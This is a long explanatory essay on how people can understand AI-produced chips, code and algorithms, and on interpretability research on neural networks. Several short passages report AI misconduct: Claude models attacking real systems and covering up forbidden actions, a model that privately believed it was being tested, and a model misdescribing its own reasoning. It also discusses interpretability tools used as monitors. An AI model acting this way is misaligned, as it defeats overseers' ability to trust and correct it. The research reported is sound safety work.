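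TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) describes Frostbite, a processor for which Architect Labs left more to its agents. People chose 25 test programs, and the agents chose an architecture based on a 1990 way of computing that treats a program as a web of nodes and repeatedly rewrites pairs of them. The team deleted the agents' first specification, which was 141 pages long, after the first circuit showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible. Swarms of agents then proposed changes and tested each one on a fast software model of the chip.

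The chip consists of small tiles, and an idle tile takes work from a busy neighbour or, if there is none to take, switches itself off. Nobody had asked for this feature, but its purpose is clear. The basic architecture also has a reason behind it. The rewrites never interfere with one another, so the chip needs no elaborate circuitry to find work that it can do in parallel.

It is less clear how much of Frostbite's advantage comes from that idea. Architect Labs reports that four tiles were 6.02 times as efficient as a simple conventional core on the ten programs the agents had used for tuning, but 3.83 times as efficient on the 15 they had not seen. The architecture may explain much of the second figure, but the difference between the two looks like a result of tuning the design to those ten programs. No one has manufactured the chip, so both figures come from models.

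## Software and algorithms written by machine

People can read the code that an AI system writes, unlike the design of a pixelated amplifier. The code is in Python, Java or another language that programmers invented for their own use, and it normally has comments and sensibly named functions. A competent programmer can eventually say what any given line is for. The main obstacle is that programmers don't have time to read all the code, though sometimes they also don't want to.

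### How much there is to read

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it disclosed that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, as LeMagIT reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, according to the news site The Decoder. The site also quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months.

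The volume of code has also grown. The Decoder reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the filing, Anthropic put the figure for the third quarter at over 45 times. The two numbers may not count the same thing, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since a needlessly long program has more of them. But someone is still responsible for all that code, and if an engineer works the same hours and is responsible for 45 times as much of it, they can give only 80 seconds to a piece that would once have had an hour.

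Programmers outside the companies that make coding agents, which aren't typical users, are also using them more. Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Finding errors in one's own program

Several experiments in 2026 measured how much programmers understand of code that they asked for but didn't write. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave small Java tasks to 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one program alone, produced another with a language model's help, and only read the description of a third. The experimenters then planted four or five errors in each program, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants, who hadn't been warned,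 to find them.

| Program | Errors found | Time spent looking | Share of those errors found from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 59% |
| Produced with the model | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 34% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | – |

Using the model cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to about 15. It later added half a minute and roughly one extra missed error in every twelve. That trade seems worthwhile unless the missed error is a serious one. However, each task called for only a single function, and the test came in the same session. Three participants who saw little or no difference expected one to appear in larger programs. Ten admitted checking the model's code only superficially, and one of these said "That's a problem for my future self" when describing how they moved on after seeing the tests pass.

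(Another participant found the unseen program easier to follow than the model's and put this down to a person having written it. A language model had written that one too.)

The loss seems to be larger when the program is longer and the tool does more of the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Some used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered up to 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

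The students with the agent built a more accurate page in less time but did much worse on the questions. In a last task, both groups had to add features with help only from the chatbot. The agent group did a little better, apparently because it started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse.

Careful reviewing may recover some of the lost understanding. Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78 per cent on the questions, compared with 62 per cent for those who let changes through automatically. But the groups had only seven and six people respectively, and the careful reviewers knew more to begin with and still averaged less than the chatbot group. Students with the agent recognised that they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent.

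### Learning the tools

A programmer also has to know the languages and libraries (collections of ready-made functions) that a program uses. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports research at Anthropic on how AI assistance affects this knowledge. Fifty-two developers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half of the developers had an AI assistant that could produce the full solution on request.

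Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. The developers who had used the assistant scored about 50 per cent and the rest about 65 per cent. (Anthropic gives the second figure as 67 in its summary, but the gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points.) The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it.

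The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people need when the AI gets something wrong. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Five of Oertel's participants also said they had learned from their own mistakes where to look for the planted ones. Flint corrected his idea of how the server worked after a misleading login error in his cloud program, a kind of correction that programmers miss when an agent fixes the error without telling them.

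Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve developers relied on it to write or debug their code, and as groups they averaged below 40 per cent. Twelve others asked it for explanations or concepts, with or without code, and as groups averaged 65 per cent or more. The best scores, 86 per cent on average, came from two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result. People chose how to use it, so those who asked good questions may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. In an early trial, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

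In Bergh (2026), *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students with ChatGPT scored 89 per cent on their code but 41 per cent when they had to recall it. Students without ChatGPT scored 69 per cent and 53 per cent. Engineers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, now that AI does the work.

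Not all the evidence agrees. Oertel and colleagues mention an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, and one with 15 in which an AI assistant improved performance but left comprehension about the same. All these studies are small, and most of the participants were students or fairly junior. The three larger experiments also used models well behind the best of 2026. A better model makes fewer mistakes for people to find, but it also gives them less reason to look at the code, so it's hard to say which way this biases the results.

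An AI system's explanations of its code may not make up for the loss. Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested a similar question with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a statement about what should be true at some point in a program, for example that a list is not empty. The programmers were bad at judging whether AI-written assertions were correct and complete, and they were overconfident in their judgements. Adding explanations in ordinary English brought no overall benefit. A module is only safe to use without looking inside if its description is accurate, and these programmers often couldn't tell whether it was.

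### Code that nobody has read

Some companies no longer read the code that AI writes for them. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at StrongDM, a security software company, whose rules forbid people to write or review code. The team writes specifications and scenarios, and AI agents write code and test it until it does what the scenarios require. McCarthy suggests that a team that spends less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI has room for improvement.

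According to daily.dev's summary, the team's first reason was an update to Claude in October 2024. After it, programs tended to improve the longer an agent worked on them, whereas errors had previously piled up. If each round of work removes more faults than it adds, another round is a substitute for a reviewer. The team also built imitations of outside services such as Slack so that its agents could test against them as often as needed.

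Mechanical Orchard, a company that replaces ageing business systems, works in a similar way. In *The Software Dark Factory*, it concedes that this approach sounds reckless but maintains that it isn't if a company knows what it wants and how it will prove that it got it. The approach is probably well suited to replacing an old system, because if that system still runs, engineers can compare its outputs with those of the new one. With a new product, somebody has to work out what the correct outputs are.

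Simon Willison, a programmer who had seen a demonstration of StrongDM's method, thought the ban on reviewing code was its most interesting part, but wondered how it could be sensible when language models are so prone to mistakes that no person would make (Willison, 2026). Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises the question of who is responsible for what the software does, and argues that existing regulation is not ready for that responsibility to shift. These objections are stronger for StrongDM than for a maker of games, because StrongDM's customers rely on its product for their own security.

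Other critics use "cognitive debt" or "comprehension debt" for code that works but that people don't understand. This extends a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for teams that ship immature code to save time and face extra work later. Writers use the terms loosely. Oertel and colleagues quote one definition that seems useful, the gap between what a person or team understands and what the work requires them to understand. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher, applies "cognitive debt" to a team's shared understanding of its system.

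On that definition, StrongDM's debt depends on what its work requires. If agents can also find and repair every fault, people may never need to understand the code, and the debt is close to zero. If the agents get stuck, people need to understand it immediately. Six of Oertel's participants described getting stuck like this with a model, repeatedly pasting in an error message and getting new code that also failed.

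Somebody who has to step in at that point can at least read the program, which nobody can do with an amplifier's pixels, but the work will be slow. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimated that people took 87 seconds to find each error in code they hadn't seen before, 42 seconds in code they had produced with a model, and 33 seconds in code they had written themselves. Those programs were short and came with clear descriptions.

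### Algorithms found by machine

When an algorithm is very short, experts can study every step. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev searched for faster ways to sort a handful of numbers by assembling processor instructions and scoring the results. For three numbers, it cut an 18-instruction routine to 17. People could soon see why the shorter routine still worked. The old one found the smallest of three numbers after an earlier comparison had already ruled one of them out, so comparing the other two was enough.

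AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, also works by search, but a language model proposes the changes and the candidates are ordinary programs. It produced a short rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres. DeepMind reported that the rule recovered about 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and said it was an advantage that engineers could read and debug it.

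The algorithms that OpenAI published in the autumn of 2026 are far harder to follow. Several of them concern the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Every MRI scanner and mobile phone computes it, as Maier (2026) notes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. The standard method since 1965, the fast Fourier transform, takes about n log n steps for n samples, or about 20 million steps for a million samples.

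In October an OpenAI model found a way to compute Fourier transforms with slightly fewer operations than the fast Fourier transform. The old method is therefore no longer the fastest "in some VERY theoretical sense", as John D. Cook, a consultant in applied mathematics, puts it in *Faster Fourier Transform* (2026). On 24 November OpenAI went much further and proved that, in the standard theoretical model of computation, the minimum number of operations for n samples is roughly n times the square root of log n. For a million samples, that would reduce the operations per sample from about 20 to about 4.5 if constant factors could be ignored, but in practice they can't. A computer has checked the proof, which shows that the result is right but doesn't help anyone understand why.

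### Multiplying in fewer steps

One of the October algorithms uses Fourier transforms to multiply whole numbers. To multiply 1234 by 5678, one can first add up the products of digits that belong in each place, without carrying. This gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652. This direct method takes 16 small multiplications for four-digit numbers and a trillion for million-digit ones. A Fourier transform turns each list of digits into another list, chosen so that the computer only has to multiply matching entries and transform the result back.

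Harvey and van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, published in 2021, got the total down to n log n steps by reducing the problem to transforms whose dimensions are all powers of two. Most specialists believed that nobody could do better. OpenAI's model built on their algorithm, but it changed how the transforms work. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, explains the change roughly as follows:

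1. The computer uses a list whose length is a product of different primes, such as 15 = 3 × 5, and arranges it as a grid. Item x goes in the position given by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Transforming the grid along one side and then the other transforms the whole list. With more primes, the grid has more dimensions.
2. It breaks each prime-sized transform into small steps called butterflies, which mix two numbers at a time. The methods for this, by Rader and Bluestein, are more than fifty years old.
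3. Normally a computer would finish one side of the grid before starting on the next. Here it works on all sides in parallel, and lines up the butterflies so that as many as possible happen together.
4. When butterflies coincide along k dimensions, they form a Walsh transform. This takes 2ᵏ numbers at the corners of a k-dimensional cube and mixes them along each axis in turn. The computer collects an enormous batch of these and does the batch slightly faster than it could do them separately.

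The saving in the last step comes from a bookkeeping trick. Two cubes with six axes each normally need six steps each, or 12 in total. Mixing twice along the same axis only swaps numbers, so a cube may start with its first axis marked as done if it finishes with that axis marked as not done. If the first cube does this, and the computer swaps the two cubes along the way by adding and subtracting them, the place where the first cube started goes from having its first axis done to having all six done, and the other place goes from none done to all but the first. Neither place needs a step for its first axis, so ten steps should be enough.

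However, the computer can only add cubes that have been mixed along the same axes. It must therefore mix the second cube along its first axis before and after the exchange, which uses up the two steps it had saved. With two cubes, the method saves nothing. It helps only when there are a great many cubes with many axes, and even then it saves very little.

In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), David Harvey, one of the two mathematicians behind the 2021 algorithm, reports that the first version of the new algorithm reduces the number of steps by a factor of only (log n) raised to the power 2⁻¹⁸². For this factor to reach 2, log n would have to be a number with about 10⁵⁴ digits. Buterin calls such algorithms "galactic", because they are only faster for inputs of a size that nobody will ever meet. Harvey still considers it a huge improvement, because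 earlier advances on the problem had gained exponentially less in theory.

Harvey was better placed than almost anyone to explain the algorithm, but by 20 October, after two weeks of hard work, understood only a small fraction of the main paper and judged the result "plausible". Harvey had given up reading the paper and was asking Claude questions about it instead. Claude seemed to take in the whole argument in minutes, and Harvey suggests that people may have to ask such systems to "explain it to me like I'm human". Harvey believes most of OpenAI's staff don't understand the papers either.

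Buterin's account, published seven weeks later, lets a patient reader answer some what-if questions without running anything. For example, two cubes would save nothing, and a 3 by 3 grid wouldn't work because the sides have to be different primes. This is a fair degree of understanding by de Regt's standard, though it covers the main idea and not the details that make up most of the proof.

An expert explanation came sooner for another of OpenAI's October results, a faster way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The computer scientist Amir Shpilka had published *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) by 27 October. Specialists can evidently work out some of these algorithms in weeks, but OpenAI released many manuscripts at once, and each one needs weeks of work from someone like Shpilka or Harvey.

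## Working out how a finished design works

Unlike Shpilka and Harvey, Thompson and Layzell had no written proofs to work from, so they studied the tone detector much as a biologist studies an animal. They disabled parts of it, fed it unusual signals, simulated it, rebuilt it and examined its ancestors. Researchers use similar methods on trained neural networks, the most closely studied machine-made artifacts. With each method, they can answer only a narrower question than "How does it work?", and experiments on an old processor show how much narrower that question is.

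### A chip with a known answer

An explanation of a mysterious device is usually hard to judge because nobody has the right answer to compare it with. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which was the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as an adder or a register (a small store for a number). Engineering students can follow this account down to individual transistors.

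Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of brain research would lead to that account. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the wiring of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on that wiring to record every transistor while the chip started up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). The chip should have been easier to study than a brain, because it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and an experimenter can change any part of it.

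### Removing parts

They first removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. None of those 385 is specific to a game, though a careless researcher could conclude that one was specific to Donkey Kong. Each belongs to a general-purpose circuit, such as an adder, that one game needed while starting up and another did not.

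Removing a part, or holding its output constant, can show that a behaviour depends on it under the test conditions, but not what the part contributes. These tests can also miss parts that matter only in combination, like the cells that Thompson's program clamped one after another until the circuit got worse. Jonas and Kording think their results would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, because any damage would then have pointed to one function.

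### Watching, and then disturbing

Simply watching a device at work can mislead people even more. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A neuroscientist who found a brain cell like that might conclude that it deals with brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they show do not deal with brightness directly. The rates probably changed because the game had moved to a different stage, which also changed the picture.

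Another analysis tested whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it found no influence in the other direction, although the accumulator does affect the registers. A third analysis reduced the activity to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These signals are important, but identifying them does not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

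A device's normal behaviour mostly reflects its task, which is part of what makes its workings hard to identify. Any working tone detector gives a steady output for each tone, however it works inside. Testing a device under unusual conditions can distinguish between explanations that predict the same normal behaviour. When Thompson and Layzell fed their circuit single pulses, it still responded correctly, so it could not have been comparing one wave with the next. But the test itself may cause the effect observed. Connecting a probe to some of the circuit's internal signals was enough to stop it from working.

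### Simulating and rebuilding

A simulation that reproduces a device's behaviour shows that its programmers included everything the behaviour depends on. If it fails, as it did for the tone detector, something is missing. Either result is useful, but neither explains how the device works. Jonas and Kording started with a simulation good enough to run the games, and they still had to work out how the processor ran them.

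Rebuilding a device in another material gives similar information. If the copy works, the original material probably wasn't essential. If it fails, either the material matters or the copy is inaccurate.

Jonas and Kording mention a more demanding kind of rebuilding. On this view, a person understands one region of a system when they can describe its inputs, its outputs and what happens in between precisely enough to build a substitute from the description. Copying every wire would also produce a working replacement, but the person who did it might not learn anything.

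### Tracing the ancestors

A mechanism may be easier to recognise soon after it first appears, before further search has refined it. To study earlier versions of a neural network, researchers only need to save copies during training. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a DeepMind chess program that learned only by playing against itself. Many familiar human chess concepts appeared inside it during training.

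Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, has watched individual neurons (units that each produce one number at a time) change during the training of language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes a neuron that at first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions. A history like this explains how a part came to respond as it does, but the rest of the network may now use its output differently.

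### Fitting a formula

In the last method, a computer searches for a short formula or program that gives the same outputs as the device for the same inputs, without examining the inside of the device. A formula is easier to read than a million numbers, and a reader can often quickly see what it predicts for extreme inputs.

In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) complain that researchers in this field tend to equate short formulas with understandable ones. These researchers like to compare their work to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but those laws describe how the planets move without explaining why. Newton's theory of gravity later provided the explanation. Rowan and Doostan would reserve "interpretable" for results whose mechanism people understand. They accept that a discovery in an area where people have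 little prior knowledge may therefore be hard to interpret, however short its formula.

A further problem with explaining an artifact is that an account can match its outputs without showing how it produces them. The hand-written sorting program in Flint's essay is short and clear, and its answers match those of the trained sorting network in every case tested. But it does not explain the network, which may sort in a completely different way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what the network computes at each layer.

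### A network that adds on a clock

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues achieved the second kind for a small network that had learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours, where the count returns to 0 after 112. On an ordinary clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. The network saw 30 per cent of the possible sums in training. It soon memorised those but got the rest wrong. Much later it began to get the rest right too, so it had evidently found a general method.

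The method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock:

1. The network represents each number as the position of a clock hand, stored as the sine and cosine of its angle. The hand for 9 is at 270° and the hand for 5 is at 150°.
2. It combines the two into a hand that has turned through both angles, using the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its partner for sines. Here 270° + 150° = 420°, the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock.
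3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the hand. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close.
4. It therefore repeats the process with hands that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. With a second hand that turns 150° per hour instead of 30°, the right answer scores 2 and no other scores more than 1.

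The real network used five speeds. Nobody had programmed trigonometry into it, but trigonometry is a sound way to do this sum, and a mathematician can see why it works.

The explanation is convincing because it predicts the effects of changes to the network. If the network works this way, deleting the sines and cosines for those five speeds should ruin its answers, and deleting those for all other speeds should do no harm. Nanda and colleagues confirmed both predictions. They also traced the same components back through training and saw that the method had been forming gradually while the network still appeared only to be memorising.

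Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that a slightly different network did the same sums differently, using the point halfway between the two hands. The two networks give the same answers, so people can tell which method each one uses only by looking inside it.

### A dead salmon

The prediction should be about a change nobody has tried yet, because a large device has enough parts to support almost any explanation made afterwards. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. In the results, activity in parts of the salmon's brain seemed to reflect the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, and some came out positive by chance.

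Several popular methods for explaining neural networks can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The paper recommends testing every explanation against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain the result is. An obvious first test is to apply the same method to an untrained network. If the method explains that network as well as the trained one, the explanation is probably not about anything the trained network learned.

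### Neurons with one main job

The clock network is tiny. For years researchers thought language models were hopelessly tangled by comparison, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous such neuron, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to untangle the first, and studied the second one instead.

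In October 2026 Cammarata argued that most of this had been a misreading. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata warned that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is examined. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent also reflects different models, better tools and a different measure, so it does not represent a fifty-fold gain in understanding.

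A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, put descriptions of neurons to the kind of test that the clock network passed. AI agents experimented on neurons in another Qwen model and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a second model then had to do three things:

- **Predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage.** It was right 95 per cent of the time, but the comparison was with random text, most of which is presumably about something else entirely. Telling near misses apart would be harder.
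- **Simulate the neuron word by word.** Switching a neuron off makes the language model's predictions worse. Putting back the simulated activity, where the neuron fires strongly, repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. This is close to Jonas and Kording's idea of a substitute built from a description.
- **Write text that makes the neuron fire.** Some of this text produced stronger firing than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

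The third result is perhaps the most impressive, since the description led to an input more extreme than any that the researchers had observed.

Anthropic's research points in the same direction. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the Bible. It does the same job in both cases, which is to add "John" to the output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

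How far this goes is disputed. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity and increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. A forum reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models of different sizes, allowing the same increase in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons in total, so it still needed about twenty times as many for each token. Someone trying to follow one step of its computation therefore has more neurons to examine, even if each one is clearer.

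The old processor raises a more basic doubt about whether describing each part explains the whole. Each of its transistors is easy to describe, and Jonas and Kording knew those descriptions before they started, but they could not recover how transistors make up an adder or how an adder serves a program. Similarly, a list of what 90 per cent of neurons do would largely answer the first section's fourth question, what each part does, but it would not show how the neurons work together. The clock network's explanation was persuasive because it showed how the parts combine to produce the answer.

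### From complete explanation to particular questions

Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to explain models completely, and spent years trying to break them down into readable components and describe how these interact. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared the goal to a highly precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

On 3 December 2026 the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while more urgent questions have come up. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what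 they write reveals less. Google DeepMind's team, which Nanda leads, made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

A partial explanation of a design can be enough to answer a particular question. Thompson and Layzell settled their worry about their circuit's long-term stability without knowing how it kept time. The same is true of language models, and researchers at two companies recently reported that neurons are much more readable than previously thought. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in them. They also examined methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, most of which seemed to hide it instead.

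### Teaching grandmasters what a machine found

People also have to be able to understand an explanation. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), a group mostly from Google DeepMind, tried to find ideas in it that people did not have and teach them to strong players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* describes their four-stage method.

They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. To find that direction, a program searched for the vector v that satisfies the constraints defining the concept and has the smallest ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Minimising this sum makes most entries zero, so the vector leaves out irrelevant information. For a plan that unfolds over several moves, the constraints cover a sequence of positions.

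Next they discarded concepts that were not new, by checking whether each vector contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. Then they tried to teach each remaining concept to another AI system that lacked it, and kept the concept only if it helped that system. Finally, they turned the concepts they had kept into chess puzzles.

In one puzzle, most players would continue attacking on the king's side by capturing with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

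Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, worked on the puzzles. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after seeing its solutions to examples of the same concepts. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans. Schut and colleagues think the ideas themselves are less of an obstacle for people than their habits about when an idea is relevant, habits that AlphaZero never acquired.

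Four people is a very small sample, and the study compared them with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Nobody gave the grandmasters an explanation in words, and they worked out the idea from examples. That still counts as some understanding by de Regt's standard, since a player who finds the queen move in a new position has recognised where it leads without running AlphaZero. But these were four of the best-trained players in chess, and an ordinary club player might have seen only a strange retreat.

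### Explanations written by AI

Few people are well placed to explain a machine's design, so it makes sense to give the job to another machine. Language models already do this for ordinary software, where they can rebuild readable source code from a finished program's processor instructions. Programmers can check the result by compiling it again and comparing it with the original program. A perfect match shows that the new code does the same thing, but not that its names and comments are right. Compiling removes those, so the model has to guess them, and it may give the name "calculate discount" to a function that calculates a tax.

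The internal states of a neural network are harder to translate, since they never had a readable version. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. One turns a list of internal numbers into a description in English, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, such descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and did not say so. The researchers confirmed this by other methods.

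They needed to, because nothing in the training explicitly rewards a description for being true or even readable. It only has to be useful to the second copy, and the two copies could in principle come to use a phrase in a way no human reader would guess. This is a milder form of Christiano's worry about searching for an artifact and its explanation together. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses tools like this to monitor its models, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

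Another approach is to explain designs during the search. *From Performance to Understanding* (Van Stein, Kononova and Bäck, 2025) proposes a cycle for automated algorithm design. A language model invents variants of an algorithm, and a benchmark measures how much each component contributes on different kinds of problem. Researchers then describe what those problems have in common and feed the resulting rules into the next round of invention. The last two steps matter most. Measuring contributions alone would be a more refined version of removing transistors, because it shows that a component helps but not why. Explaining why requires identifying the feature of the problem that the component exploits. No algorithm is best for every possible problem, so an explanation of why one works well has to specify which problems it works well on.

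The easiest method is to ask the machine how it did something. Anthropic says one purpose of its interpretability research is to detect cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing. Its researchers described a simple case in 2025, when they traced how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One group of internal signals estimated the approximate sum, while another determined that the last digit must be 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method is correct, and it is how people explain addition in the text the model learned from, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model.

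## Whether some designs are beyond human understanding

Anyone who tries to explain a finished design assumes that it has an explanation and that a person could understand it. Some writers expect machines to produce designs that people will never understand, however long they study them. Others hold that people can in principle understand anything that has an explanation.

### A plan without the physics

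In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, imagines sending the plan of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study the plan and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to defeat people with strategies whose success they likewise couldn't explain, even after seeing them.

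The missing physics is short, though, and Discover's *Reviews* (1999) explains it in a few sentences. A substance cools when it expands and warms when it is compressed, so a machine can let a fluid expand in coils, blow the room's air over them, and then compress the fluid again. In a real machine most of the cooling comes from the fluid evaporating, and people in hot countries were already using evaporation to cool water in porous jars. In an afternoon, a visitor could probably teach a bright potter enough to predict what would happen if somebody wrapped the outdoor coils in blankets. So the example shows that a plan is not an explanation, but it doesn't show that the people who received the plan couldn't have understood an explanation.

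The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem makes a similar point in *His Master's Voice*, in a passage that Lem.pl's *Black hole* quotes. An Egyptian of Amenhotep's time could not understand a letter written today, because he would lack the concepts as well as the language. But modern readers have brains much like the Egyptian's, and they learned those concepts from other people.

A design is harder to understand if it depends on physics that nobody knows. Thompson's tone detector may be a small example, since its timing depends on an effect that he and Layzell could not identify. Even then, the obstacle is something people haven't discovered yet.

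The history of science gives some reason to think they usually get there. In 1919 newspapers reported that only a dozen people in the world could understand Einstein's general theory of relativity, which undergraduates now study. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds an example from biology. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were again accepting a "vital principle" beyond physical and chemical forces, and they have since managed without one. (So Yudkowsky appears on both sides of this argument. He thinks that people could in principle come to understand intelligence, but that they are nowhere near doing so.)

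This record is less reassuring than it looks, because textbooks contain only the physics that people managed to understand. It also concerns things that happen repeatedly. Yudkowsky and Soares treat repetition as a clue that there is something to understand. Fire burns in much the same way in many places, so they reason that something regular must lie behind it. The laws behind a radio chip are regular in this sense, but a particular arrangement of its pixels may occur only once. They also concede that a language model may have no description that is both complete and short, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be in a thousand different places.

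### The king and the camels

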